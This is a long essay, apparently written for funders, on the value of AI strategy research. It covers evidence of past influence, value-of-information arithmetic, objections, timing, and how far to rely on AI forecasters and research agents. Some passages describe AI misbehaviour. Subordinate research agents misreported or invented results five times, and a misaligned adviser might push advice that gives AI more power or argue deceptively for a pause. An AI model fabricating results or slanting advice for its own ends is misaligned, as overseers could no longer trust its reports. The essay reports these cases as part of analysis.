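Even so, the retrospective is weak evidence of influence. It is a first-hand account of briefings and friendships, written without access to the other advice that officials received. The work it mentions was also chosen after the outcomes were known. Between November 2005 and July 2007 the institute produced 40 journal papers and 43 other articles and chapters. If each of those 83 pieces had a 5 per cent chance of resembling some later policy by luck, about four would, and a retrospective could present all four as foresight.

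The section on failures covers poor relations with the university, messages that other departments misunderstood, and a structure too informal for a growing staff. It doesn't address whether any of the research did harm, although people had for years accused the field of speeding up the race.

Sandberg had nothing to gain from his admissions, so they deserve more trust than his claims of success. For example, he says that researchers in the early years sometimes worked on less relevant topics to pay the bills, and that the institute never spent a large part of its biggest grant because the faculty had frozen hiring. His account is also useful for names and dates, which outsiders can check against other records. To learn what the research changed, a funder should look for testimony from someone who made a decision the research may have influenced and who had no reason to flatter the institute.

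### Ranking the cases by strength of evidence

The list below is ranked by how strong the evidence is that research changed a decision. The two policies on computing power have separate entries because the evidence for them differs so much.

| Rank | Case | Best evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Capability thresholds at AI companies | Anthropic credited ARC Evals in the policy itself | Governments were already asking for safety policies |
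| 2 | Welfare work at Anthropic | A co-author of the recommendations joined the company, which cited them | Staff might have started the work anyway |
| 3 | Training-compute thresholds | The same number appeared in a paper and then in an order | It was an obvious round number |
| 4 | *Superintelligence* and OpenAI | Altman praised the book months before he proposed the project | He and Musk had other reasons |
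| 5 | Ord and the UN report | Ord advised the office, and the report contains his field's vocabulary | The main proposals are older, and his institute is the source |
| 6 | Chip export controls | People from CSET went to work in the White House | The government had restricted chips before |

Ranking the cases by how much was at stake would change their order. OpenAI and the chip controls have affected the world far more than a feature that lets a chatbot end a conversation, but the evidence about both is worse. This is partly because large decisions have many causes, and partly because the people who make them have more reason to keep their discussions private.

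In the best-supported cases, the decision-makers already agreed with the researchers. Anthropic's founders, for example, worried about AI risk before anyone proposed a policy to them. No case in the table clearly shows research changing the mind of a powerful person who initially opposed it.

New documents could change the ranking. The chip controls would move close to the top if the memos behind the October 2022 rules became public and quoted CSET's recommendations, but would hardly belong on the list if the memos dealt only with Huawei and Chinese weapons.

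## The arguments for and against doing more of it

Past strategy research has influenced some decisions, but the record is too patchy to show that another million dollars would do much good. The usual argument for spending it comes from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). "For many key parameters, we are radically uncertain even about their sign," he wrote, in a passage quoted by Rozendal and colleagues. He meant that we don't know whether more of them would help or harm. Bostrom thought analysis had especially high expected value under such uncertainty, because it would help people aim everything they did afterwards.

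Funders risk wasting money if they know that a project helps but not how much, and they risk making things worse if they don't know whether it helps or harms.

### What a study is worth

The value of information is how much better a decision is expected to turn out if one learns something before making it. Suppose the foundation could campaign to merge the leading American AI projects into one, which might ease the race or help a small group seize power. To use invented numbers, the campaign has a 60 per cent chance of raising the probability of a good outcome by 1 percentage point and a 40 per cent chance of lowering it by 1 point. Acting now would therefore raise that probability by an expected 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points.

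The foundation could first pay for a study that identifies the sign correctly 75 per cent of the time, and campaign only if the study favours the merger. There are four possible results.

| | Study favours the merger | Study opposes it |
|---|---|---|
| The campaign would help | 45% | 15% |
| The campaign would harm | 10% | 30% |

The campaign goes ahead only in the first column, so the plan is worth 0.45 − 0.10 = 0.35 points, which is 0.15 more than without the study.

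A study that is right 60 per cent of the time adds nothing. When it opposes the merger, the campaign is still as likely to help as to harm, so the foundation gains nothing by cancelling it. In general, if *p* is the chance that the action helps (at least one half) and *r* is the chance that the study is right, then

gain from the study = *r* − *p*

or zero if *r* is smaller than *p*. The study has to be right more often than the funder's first guess. If the foundation were already 90 per cent sure that the campaign would help, a study with 75 per cent accuracy shouldn't change its mind. Bostrom's argument therefore supports research on questions where people are close to evenly torn, and gives much less support to research on the rest.

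If a campaign to keep the projects apart were also possible, and would do as much good as the merger would do harm, the foundation could act on either verdict, and the gain would double to 0.3 points.

The campaign may achieve less if the foundation waits for the study before starting it. The better plan is worth 0.35 points, so a delay that destroys more than about 43 per cent of the effect leaves the foundation worse off than if it had acted immediately. If the campaign's effect would shrink steadily to nothing over a year, the foundation could wait about five months. Paying for the study can also reduce the effect, because that money can no longer go to the campaign.

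The foundation may also need other people to act on the result. The next table shows how large a loss from delay would cancel the gain, assuming that people who ignore the study still wait for it to finish and then campaign whatever the result.

| Accuracy of the study | If everyone heeds it | If there is a 50% chance that they do | If there is a 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
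| 75% | 43% | 27% | 13% |
| 90% | 60% | 43% | 23% |
| 100% | 67% | 50% | 29% |

Even a perfect study isn't worth a long wait if decision makers will probably ignore it. The case for waiting is weaker still if an ignored study means nobody campaigns at all, perhaps because the political moment has passed. The study with 75 per cent accuracy would then need at least a 57 per cent chance of being heeded for waiting to match acting now.

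Rozendal and colleagues themselves wrote that the field might already know enough to act and lack only powerful people willing to do it. In that case, the money would do more good if it went to lobbying. They thought it was hard to tell whether this was true.

### The claim that open questions hold up policy

In 2017 some people in the field went further than Bostrom and argued that unanswered strategic questions were holding up most concrete policy work on advanced AI. Nobody knew whether to ask for tighter or looser intellectual property law, a national AI laboratory, or strict liability for accidents. Lobbying for the wrong answer could be hard to undo, since legislatures seldom pass a law and then reverse it, and an arms race is easier to start than to stop. On this view, only three or four recommendations to governments were safe, such as funding safety research and avoiding an arms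 race. Most people who wanted to help would have to build skills and contacts until a few researchers had disentangled the questions.

If this is right, each strategist affects the value of many other people's work. Roughly 1,100 people work in AI safety, so an extra strategist who made their work 0.1 per cent more valuable would add slightly more than hiring one more of them. A strategist whose bad advice made their work 0.1 per cent less valuable would cancel out the work of more than one full-time person.

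Some readers doubted the claim at the time because they thought the field already had plenty of well-defined questions that ordinary researchers could answer. People who are good at disentanglement also seemed to be rare, and the only reliable sign of the ability was having done it before, so more money might not produce much more disentanglement. One of the people who made the argument no longer endorses it.

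Governments also acted before strategists had answers. The United States, for example, imposed its chip controls while strategists still disagreed about them. The open questions left people unable to tell which policies to support. That is still a good reason for research, though a weaker one than the 2017 claim.

It also means that the foundation can't assume others will wait while it studies the problem. Rozendal and colleagues worried in 2019 that governments would adopt national AI policies too early and find them hard to reverse. They recommended persuading governments to wait. If that failed, they thought it could be right to step in to limit the damage, even with incomplete knowledge.

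### When each kind of research pays

Rozendal and colleagues also proposed a model of how the value of research changes as a field matures. In their model, the total value at each level (values, strategy and tactics) follows an S-curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then slowly again.

Progress in strategy research is slow at first because researchers have to disentangle vague problems and, when unsure of their values, often pick questions that turn out not to matter. It speeds up later as clearer values narrow down the questions and each good study suggests several more. It slows again when researchers have answered the big questions or found them intractable. The remaining questions are conceptually hard, need information that nobody has yet, or belong to tactics. At that point, the next grant would do more good in tactics research.

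The model allows for work at more than one level. Moral philosophers may be most useful continuing with moral philosophy, because their skills don't transfer easily. A few people should start on tactics early, partly because their attempts may expose flaws in the strategy. But Rozendal and colleagues thought extra effort should go mainly to strategy, and urged donors to fund more of it and accept that some projects would fail. They were writing for an organisation that does strategy research, and they gave no measurements of where the field was on its curve.

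Those measurements would be hard to get, because the two slow parts of the curve look alike. Suppose the total value of a field after *x* person-years of research is

total value = 100 / (1 + *e*^((50 − *x*)/10))

where *e* is about 2.718.

| Person-years so far | Total value | Added by the last 10 person-years |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 3 |
| 30 | 12 | 7 |
| 50 | 50 | 23 |
| 70 | 88 | 15 |
| 80 | 95 | 7 |
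| 90 | 98 | 3 |

The ten person-years of research leading up to the 30th added 7 units of value, and so did the ten leading up to the 80th. A funder should pay for much more research at 30 person-years but move on to tactics at 80. To tell which point it has reached, the funder needs to know whether each batch of work is adding more than the one before. Nobody has a unit for measuring strategic insight, so people with the same evidence can disagree about this.

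### Analysis without data may have run out

A commenter on the article by Rozendal and colleagues argued that people can do only a limited amount of useful strategy research without data or practical experience, and that the field had already done most of it. Earlier work had produced insights, such as that the risk of extinction from human activity is far larger than the risk from natural disasters. But the commenter could not point to enough comparable results from the previous five years, despite the resources that groups such as the Future of Humanity Institute had invested.

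Many crucial considerations might remain undiscovered, but the commenter doubted that researchers at their desks could reliably find them. More modest factual projects seemed better to the commenter, such as listing capability milestones for forecasters or interviewing American officials about how well they understood AI.

One of the article's co-authors agreed that strategy with no data was useless, but said that a little data could help a lot. Deciding which data to collect is also a strategic question. This is a good answer to anyone who wants to gather facts before thinking about strategy, because there are far too many facts to gather. The commenter replied that Convergence Analysis could settle the matter by producing valuable results within a few years.

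Seven years later, the record mostly supports the commenter on the need for data and experience. The clearest evidence of influence is for the capability thresholds that AI companies adopted, and a group that tests AI systems did much of the work on them. But newer research also shows that a new source of data can start a new S-curve on strategy questions that looked finished. The model behind *AI 2027*, for example, used METR's time horizons, which did not exist in 2019.

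### Learning by acting

In *Research vs. non-research work to improve the world*, Magnus Vinding, who writes about how to reduce suffering, sets out the case for action before arguing for more research. He says that people who act learn practical lessons they could not get from reading and reflection. Rozendal and colleagues similarly say that it's hard to know how receptive officials are without talking to them. Vinding adds that people who act find out sooner whether what they are doing works, and that visible progress keeps them motivated. He also says that people may put off acting because reading and thinking are more comfortable.

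Vinding replies that one more layer of crucial considerations can reverse the verdict on an action. Experience of running a merger campaign, for example, is little help if the merger is a mistake. People are also biased towards action, because being seen to do something shows that they care. Vinding suggests that every dedicated altruist spend about a year each studying values, which problems matter most and how to address them. Together, this would take less than 10 per cent of a 40-year career.

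The 10 per cent figure assumes that the important decisions are spread over those 40 years. If an intelligence explosion starts around 2030, someone who began Vinding's three years in late 2026 would finish with only months left to use what they had learned.

A small trial can combine acting with learning. Suppose the foundation spends a tenth of its budget on a pilot that does a tenth of the full campaign's good or harm and shows, with 75 per cent accuracy, whether the campaign helps or harms. If the foundation spends the rest only when the pilot's result is favourable, the whole plan is worth about 0.34 points, compared with 0.25 for a desk study with 65 per cent accuracy. But if the pilot could do all of the full campaign's harm, for example by convincing officials that the idea is a power grab, the plan would be worth only about 0.07, less than acting at full scale without a test.

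Some ways of learning from government carry little risk. The commenter on the S-curve article suggested interviewing officials, working in government and studying past cases. One of the article's authors accepted the point, and his own warning about acting too early applied to attempts to change things.

The case for learning by acting is strongest for questions about how officials, companies and voters behave now. It's much weaker for questions such as whether an agreement would hold once one side was months from superintelligence, because nobody can test that safely.

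### Mistakes that nobody notices

A strategist who gives bad advice about superintelligence may never find out, or may find out too late to correct it, whereas a company with a bad strategy usually loses money and finds out. Rozendal and colleagues call strategy research self-correcting because researchers can change their methods as they learn. But they also admit that it is hard to judge a particular project's value even after it is finished, so it is unclear what researchers would base their corrections on.

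A study that people trust too much can be worse than no study. If the foundation believes the merger study is right 75 per cent of the time, but the true figure is 55 per cent, following it is worth 0.15 points, compared with 0.2 for acting without it. The foundation would need to check about 60 of a researcher's verdicts against answers learned later to tell, with reasonable confidence, whether the researcher is right 75 per cent of the time or 60 per cent. No strategist has close to that many settled verdicts on what makes superintelligence go better.

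Researchers can get feedback on smaller questions. *AI 2027* graded its predictions for 2025, and titotal found problems in its model within months. A strategist could also predict which companies will admit inspectors next year, or how large a lead the top company will have. Good scores on these predictions would be some evidence of judgment, but they would not show that the strategist can tell whether a merger is dangerous.

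Direct action has the same weakness. Campaigners soon learn whether governments have signed a treaty, but not whether the treaty made extinction less likely. The lack of feedback is therefore a reason for modesty about both research and campaigns, and doesn't favour either. Within research, it favours work that makes some predictions that could soon be proved wrong.

### Effects that nobody can foresee

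Philosophers use the word cluelessness for the problem that an action's unforeseeable effects may be far larger than its foreseeable ones. Suppose the merger campaign has a foreseeable benefit of 1 unit, and also leads, centuries later, to either a gain or a loss of 100 units. If the gain and the loss are equally likely, they cancel out and the campaign is still worth 1 unit. But a 51 per cent chance of the gain would make it worth 3 units, and a 49 per cent chance would make it worth −1. If we can't tell which of these probabilities is right, we don't know whether to run the campaign.

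More research may not help, because a study of the merger would have to predict these distant effects correctly. The study would also have unforeseeable effects of its own, depending, for example, on who reads it and what they build.

Vinding replies in *Radical uncertainty about outcomes need not imply (similarly) radical uncertainty about strategies* (2022) that people often know how to act well without knowing what will happen. Chess players can't predict how a game will unfold, but they know not to give away pieces for nothing. Engineers on a large project don't know which problems will come up, but they still plan in ways that let them cope. Vinding accepts that winning a game or completing a project is a much narrower aim than improving the whole future, and that strategy becomes more uncertain as the aim gets broader. But Vinding thinks some strategies would probably remain fairly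 reliable, such as building up a movement and its resources, promoting concern about suffering, and promoting cooperation.

Chess players learned their rules of thumb from an enormous number of finished games, all with the same definition of winning. Strategists working on superintelligence have no past cases to learn from, and people disagree about what would count as a good outcome. So the chess analogy shows that reliable strategies can exist despite uncertain outcomes, but not that anyone has found them for superintelligence.

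The reply also gives only limited support to more strategy research. If building capacity and cooperation are good in almost any future, a foundation can fund them now without a long study. Research is more useful for choices these rules don't settle, such as whether to merge the AI projects, but cluelessness is most serious for those choices.

A narrower goal makes the problem smaller. Someone who wants to prevent a catastrophe in the next twenty years, for the sake of the people who would die in it, doesn't have to predict the next thousand years, but they still have to work out which actions make the catastrophe less likely.

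### Whose assumptions the research uses

*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) argues that a small and unusual group has set the assumptions of existential risk research. The paper calls this group's outlook the techno-utopian approach. It combines transhumanism, total utilitarianism (the view that we should create as much well-being as possible, including by adding happy people) and strong longtermism, which in some cases requires choosing whatever has the best effects on the far future. Few people hold all three views. The paper cites a survey in which less than a quarter of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. Most of the field's researchers are in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and rich donors pay for much of the work.

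These views affect the results. Under Bostrom's early definition, an existential catastrophe includes permanent failure to reach very advanced technology, so a fair and sustainable society that lasted a billion years without much technological progress would count as one. Cremer and Kemp complain that Toby Ord's *The Precipice* names AI as the largest risk but recommends research on how to build it safely, rather than measures to delay it or put it under democratic control. They think many in the field assume that nobody can stop a powerful technology. Their counterexample is the 1976 treaty against military weather modification, which seems to have curtailed research on it.

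They also warn of response risk, the risk that a response to one danger creates another. Almost any measure can look justified if extinction seems to be at stake. Governments have often used emergencies to gain powers they later kept. In the United States, the threat of nuclear war led to a system in which the president alone can order a launch.

The objection bears directly on the value-of-information argument. Cremer and Kemp quote a calculation of Bostrom's that assumes a 1 per cent chance of 10^54 people existing in the future. On those figures, cutting the risk of extinction by one part in 10^40 would be worth a trillion lives. With stakes that high, any study even slightly better than a guess would seem more important than any help for people alive today. Cremer and Kemp suggest requiring a risk to pass a threshold of plausibility before it gets much attention, to keep tiny probabilities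 from dominating the calculation.

Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that an unrepresentative view can be correct and that most people would agree extinction is worth avoiding. They call for a different kind of research, judged by a wider group of people. They want researchers to state their values openly, separate estimates of risk from the ethics of extinction, and let the public help decide which risks are worth taking. A funder who accepted all of this might spend more on strategy research but give less of the money to the usual groups.

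Some of their criticism is now out of date. By 2026, plans for slowing down or stopping AI were near the centre of the field, and *AI 2040* recommends one of them. But how long a delay should be still depends on whose welfare counts, as it did in Bostrom's analysis of openness.

The objection applies most to research that ranks outcomes or sets goals. It applies less to findings about whether inspectors can detect a secret training run, although researchers' values may still affect whether they study that question.

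### If superintelligence is the wrong premise

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the assumption behind most of this research. They consider superintelligence, as people usually describe it, an incoherent idea. *AI as Normal Technology*, their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did, because companies must turn new methods into products and then people and organisations must change how they work. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years, until their owners had redesigned the buildings and the jobs around it.

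If they are right, some policies against superintelligence would do harm. Limiting powerful AI to a few companies might help contain a superintelligence, but it would also concentrate the market, and a flaw in one model could then affect everyone who relied on it. Open models spread power and help defenders, but could let a superintelligence escape. They see little use in compromise between the two policies, since each worsens the danger that the other reduces.

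Critics also object to estimates of the chance of catastrophe. Insurers can count past car accidents, and poker players can calculate odds from the rules, but forecasters of AI catastrophe have no past cases or precise models to work from. A funder can reply that every choice implies some view of the odds, even if nobody writes it down. Still, the objection is a good reason to run sensitivity tests instead of relying on one figure.

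Narayanan and Kapoor still support research. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they call reducing uncertainty a "first-rate policy goal" and want governments to fund studies of how people misuse AI in practice and joint projects between researchers who disagree. They also recommend policies that would help regardless of which side is right, such as early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and mandatory reporting of serious incidents.

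AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the *AI 2027* team's reply, predicts that AI will start improving itself within two to ten years and become so capable that arguments about what AI can't do will no longer apply.

The two sides found more agreement than they had expected. In November 2025 they co-wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* for Asterisk. They agreed that AI systems should not control critical systems such as nuclear weapons, that independent auditors should examine the most advanced models, and that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous. They also agreed that if, within a decade, developers built and deployed AI as capable as top human experts at virtually everything, it would not be a normal technology. Both sides wanted measurements that would show early which future was coming.

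Research on such measurements is a good test of Bostrom's argument. Limiting powerful AI to a few companies, like the merger campaign, may help in one future and do harm in the other. A measurement that identified the right future 75 per cent of the time would have the value calculated earlier, and both sides could accept the result.

Events in 2026 gave some evidence against the normal view. Narayanan and Kapoor thought the risks came mainly from deploying AI, but the Hugging Face break-in happened during a test, and METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that AI is already speeding up AI research. That doesn't refute them, because they argued that the economy would adapt slowly even if AI methods improved very fast. But in a footnote to Asterisk's joint essay, they accept that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI begins to improve itself.

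### How far each objection reaches

| Objection | Research it applies to | Research that mostly escapes it |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis without data has run out | Desk reasoning that uses no new facts | Work based on new measurements or inside knowledge |
| Acting teaches more | Questions about how people and institutions behave now | Questions that nobody can test safely |
| Mistakes go unnoticed | All strategy research | None, but the problem is smaller where predictions can fail soon |
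| Nobody can foresee the long-run effects | All research judged by its effects on the far future | Work aimed at preventing a catastrophe in the next few decades |
| A small group sets the assumptions | Research that ranks outcomes or sets goals | Most studies of what is technically feasible |
| Superintelligence is the wrong premise | Research that takes superintelligence for granted | Research that tests the premise or looks for policies that help either way |

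Of the six objections, only the lack of feedback applies to every kind of strategy research, though cluelessness applies to nearly all of it. Both also apply to campaigns and laws, so neither is a reason to move money from research to action. The other four are more useful to a funder because they help it choose which research to support.

For the merger study, the foundation would hire people who have worked inside AI companies and governments, and have them interview others who still do. The researchers would examine earlier cases in which governments merged rival projects, say whose welfare they had counted, and check whether the merger would still be worthwhile if AI turned out to be a normal technology. They would also make predictions that the foundation could check within a year. The foundation would still have to judge whether these steps made the study more than 60 per cent likely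 to be right. If they didn't, the money would be better spent on the campaign.

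## When to do the research and how much to leave to AI systems

Instead of paying for the merger study now, the foundation could wait for more evidence or leave the question to more capable AI. Waiting makes sense for a question like whether other AI companies are speeding up as Anthropic has, since next year's measurements should help answer it regardless of what strategists do. Leaving a question to AI makes sense only if the answer will still be useful when it comes.

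### The case for postponing questions

*Which questions can't we punt*, a forum post by researchers at Forethought, argues that strategists should postpone much of what they now study. They have more open questions than they can handle, and AI will eventually make far more research possible. A finding that nobody uses before then will add very little to what AI-aided researchers produce. The post therefore recommends concentrating on decisions in an "early period", which ends shortly after the world's capacity for strategy research reaches 100 times today's. It roughly guesses that reaching that capacity will take five years, with a range of 1.5 to 15.

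A reader who replied to *Which questions can't we punt* worked out how much this should change a researcher's priorities. Suppose that doubling the research on a topic halves the value of the next study, and let *p* be the chance that 100 times as much research arrives in time. Compared with a world where no such help is coming,

relative value of a study now = (1 − *p*) + *p* / 100

This is about one half when *p* is 50 per cent and 11 per cent when *p* is 90 per cent. Topics often differ in value by more than a factor of two, so a 50 per cent chance of later help is often not enough reason to switch topics.

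The reader doubted that *p* exceeds 90 per cent for many topics, because the intelligence explosion might happen inside a company that does no strategy research, outsiders might have no access to its systems, or AI might master engineering long before philosophy. One of the post's writers thought 90 per cent was easier to reach. He suggested that people living before the industrial revolution could reasonably have predicted that humanity would have far more capacity to think about space before anyone went to the moon.

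### Two tests for a question

A funder can split Bostrom's time-sensitivity test into two questions. Will someone have to make an irreversible decision before better research arrives? Will later researchers find the problem much easier?

| | Later researchers will find it much easier | Later researchers won't find it much easier |
|---|---|---|
| An irreversible decision may come first | How should companies treat AI systems that might be conscious? Take cheap precautions and avoid fixed rules | How can countries verify a slowdown? Research it now |
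| No irreversible decision is likely to come first | How should humanity divide the resources of other star systems? Leave it | How can beings of vastly different abilities live together well? Let a few people start |

Verification belongs in the top right because AI could speed up the design of inspection equipment more easily than the politics. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that treaties can take years to negotiate, perhaps even with superintelligent help. Some bargains are also possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of future power and resources to a 20 per cent chance of all of it, but once one of them has won, it has no reason to share.

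The science of AI welfare may improve a great deal, but habits that companies form now could last. The post suggests postponing detailed questions, such as how companies should respond to different kinds of self-reports from AI systems. One reader thought preventing bad norms was worth some work today. Anthropic's decision to let its models end abusive conversations fits this part of the grid, because the company gives up little by it and can reverse it.

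Forethought's own publications seem to conflict on space. The post recommends postponing most work on it, while *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues for starting early because governments may soon make new agreements. Most of the conflict disappears if claims within the Solar System are treated separately from the division of other galaxies. Rules about the former are more urgent, because a country that grabbed resources within the Solar System could turn a brief lead into lasting dominance. The larger division can be left to people who know more, and governments could agree not to send settlement probes beyond the Solar System for now.

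The question in the bottom right may need new theory in which each step depends on the last. A hundred times as many researchers would not finish this work a hundred times sooner, so starting early is worthwhile, even on a small scale.

The grid depends on guesses about what AI will be good at and when. In case these guesses are wrong, the post recommends a quick first analysis even of questions that can wait. People who have tried a question themselves are also better at telling whether an AI system has answered it well.

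### If there is little time

If superintelligence is a year or two away, a two-year study will probably finish too late to inform the decision it was meant for, and waiting for it has its own drawbacks. This is a reason to act on current best guesses. 80,000 Hours argues that speculative risks still deserve some of the limited time available, even though other risks seem to have already begun, because nobody knows which ones will turn out to be urgent. It also argues that it would be unwise to count on automating macrostrategy soon.

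Decisions made in haste also most need analysis prepared beforehand. Robert Kennedy, who helped negotiate an end to the Cuban Missile Crisis, believed that his brother's government would have taken a much riskier course if it had been forced to decide within 24 hours. If AI speeds up future crises, leaders will have no time to do the analysis once a crisis begins. Eric Drexler's essay *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, published on AI Prospects, recommends contingency plans for this reason. Under its approach, governments can keep their present policies for now, but they should work out in advance how they would build defensive systems and verify an agreement if mounting danger made them reconsider.

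Short timelines therefore count against long studies more than against research in general. The foundation could commission a ten-page brief for use in the week after a serious AI accident, setting out which inspections to demand first and which concessions would make those inspections useless. Dafoe's warning that plans written years ahead almost always fail applies mostly to the details, so the brief should explain the purpose of each demand. Negotiators could then change the details of a demand while keeping its purpose.

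### How well AI systems forecast

Forecasting is the part of strategy work where researchers have the best measurements of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's test, ForecastBench, uses Brier scores, which are the average of

(forecast probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25, and lower is better. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, superforecasters led the best language models by 0.017, roughly a year of AI progress. The institute expected the models to catch up around November 2026.

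AI systems seem to have caught up with superforecasters early. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were no longer statistically distinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, had a *p*-value of 0.41, which means that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41 per cent of the time. The values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16, so the case that they have caught up is weaker.

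Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from 2024, so the institute has to estimate how superforecasters would do on today's questions. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute accepts the point and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

A more important objection for strategy is that a system could do well on the test by copying market prices. Some of the questions come from prediction markets, and entrants receive the market's current price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, examined 527 entrants, human and AI. Among those with enough settled market questions, 442 did worse than the price they had received, and none clearly beat it after a correction for the number of tests run. A strategist would have no such price to copy when judging whether merging the AI projects would make a power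 grab more likely.

Live contests give better evidence of independent skill. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, AI systems took first, second and fifth place among hundreds of entrants in the Metaculus Cup, which ended on 5 September. A developer of one AI forecaster had also turned $35 into $1.94 million on a prediction market in seven months. Nobody can make that profit by copying market prices, but many people try to beat the market, and the most successful trader may also have been lucky.

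Professional forecasters did better against bots in other comparisons on Metaculus, which runs the cup. *AI forecasting in 2026* lists four quarterly contests from mid-2024 to mid-2025 in which bots trailed the professionals, by 20 points in the last. Metaculus (2026) projected in February that AI would pass the professionals by mid-2027. Part of the difference is that Metaculus's leaderboard gives ordinary models a standard prompt. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* puts those models about six months behind specialised forecasting systems.

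AI forecasters are also fast. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with one of these companies estimates that a language model can do a week of his research in half an hour. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a system that took five minutes to estimate a 7 per cent chance that American respiratory infections will halve by 2040, though nobody can check that forecast until then.

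### The forecasts that strategists need

Strategists mostly want to know what an action would cause, which is different from predicting what will happen. As an invented example, suppose there is an even chance of a serious AI accident, and governments frightened by one would be more likely to sign a treaty.

| | Chance that governments sign | Risk of catastrophe with a treaty | Risk without one |
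|---|---|---|---|
| After an accident | 60% | 15% | 20% |
| If there is no accident | 10% | 4% | 6% |

The treaty reduces the risk in both rows. Yet a forecaster would be correct to put the chance of a catastrophe at 13 per cent if governments sign and 10 per cent if they don't, because most treaties follow accidents. A funder who mistook that difference for the treaty's effect would oppose the treaty.

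The Forecasting Research Institute found about a year ago that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions of this kind than on ordinary ones. To study causal forecasts, the institute is using Freeciv, a computer strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens. Skill at the game may not carry over to world politics.

Forecasts about AI itself have been unusually poor. In the summer of 2026 the top human and AI forecasters gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, which are famous unsolved problems in mathematics, within the year. Astral Codex Ten counts this among several cases where they underestimated AI. The institute's experts also said that telling an AI forecaster to assume rapid progress doesn't help, because the forecaster raises all its AI estimates without working out what would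 follow from that progress.

### Agents that attempted open-ended research

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could do a whole research project. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They had six days for each question, $3,000 of model use, rented processors and web access. An author of each original paper then reviewed the result as a conference submission. The two results scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

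The agents did all the engineering, although nine of eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected errors that the agents couldn't fix. The agents' judgment was much worse than their engineering. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. Both agents dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak experiments. AI reviewers repeatedly rejected the drafts and found many of the faults that human reviewers later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both agents finished with more than half of the model budget unspent.

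A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways, except that it used up its budget in just over two days. Agents showed some honesty by reporting negative results instead of inventing positive ones. Five times, a subordinate agent misreported or made up a result, and the supervising agent caught it each time.

Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written the submissions, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Some of the project's leaders, including Kapoor and Narayanan, were already known for doubting that runaway superintelligence is near. They disclosed this and released the reviews for others to judge. Companies have since released stronger models, so the result describes the models of mid-2026 and may not hold for long.

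### Tools for collective decisions

AI could also help groups reason and negotiate. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that governments could negotiate through AI delegates, which would exchange their governments' secrets, report only the deal they reach and forget the rest. Drexler proposes using AI to find shared interests and work out agreements too complex for people to negotiate unaided. Neither source describes a trial with real governments.

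The nearest measurement is an experiment on individuals, in which short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20 per cent, and the effect lasted a couple of months. This is encouraging if the system is right, but a system with the same ability could also talk an official out of a correct belief.

### Why strategy is harder to automate than mathematics or code

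Developers can't train a model on strategy as they do on code or formal proofs, because a computer can't check whether a plan for superintelligence is right. Forecasting companies can train their systems on past events by hiding later information, although it often leaks in, but superintelligence has no past cases to train on. If an AI judges the plans instead, someone still has to check its judgment. The AI reviewers in the NeurIPS experiment rejected two bad papers, but without a good paper for comparison, Kirgis and colleagues couldn't tell whether the reviewers recognised quality or would have rejected any paper.

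An AI adviser may also be biased, perhaps towards what its user already believes. A misaligned system might recommend whatever gives AI more power. Drexler suggests comparing systems with different biases, but this helps little if the systems all make the same mistakes, as with votes among researchers.

Developers have a stake in the answers too. A company that sells AI would lose money if its model's advice led governments to halt development. Developers can also limit what their models will help with, as Anthropic did when it restricted Claude Fable 5's abilities in advanced AI research. That restriction may be sensible, but a company could use the same control to weaken advice it dislikes, and users might not notice.

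Some people want to make AI better at strategy despite these problems. *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach* argues that a competent system might realise that rapid self-improvement is too dangerous and help people arrange a pause. It adds that the effort could backfire if the system is misaligned. People would find it hard to tell whether a very persuasive argument for a pause came from a trustworthy system or from one trying to delay its competitors.

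### Dividing the work

The foundation can use AI heavily for tasks whose results people can check, and keep the choices that depend on values or untested judgment.

| Task | What AI systems can do | Check that people should keep |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering facts and past cases | Most of the search | Read a sample of the original sources |
| Forecasting events within a year | The first estimate | Keep each system's score, including on questions with no market price |
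| Estimating what a strategy would cause | Several separate estimates, with reasons | Rebuild the causal chain and look for common causes, such as the accident behind the treaty |
| Finding objections | Long lists from different companies' systems | Decide which ones could reverse the conclusion |
| Choosing goals and making the recommendation | Criticism of drafts | Make the decision and answer for it |

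People should write down their own view before reading the AI's advice, so that they can see what changed their minds. Before an agent abandons an idea, someone should read the test that the idea failed, because the NeurIPS agents gave up on ideas too easily. The foundation should also put the question of whether to slow AI development to people who don't work for an AI company or depend on one for money.

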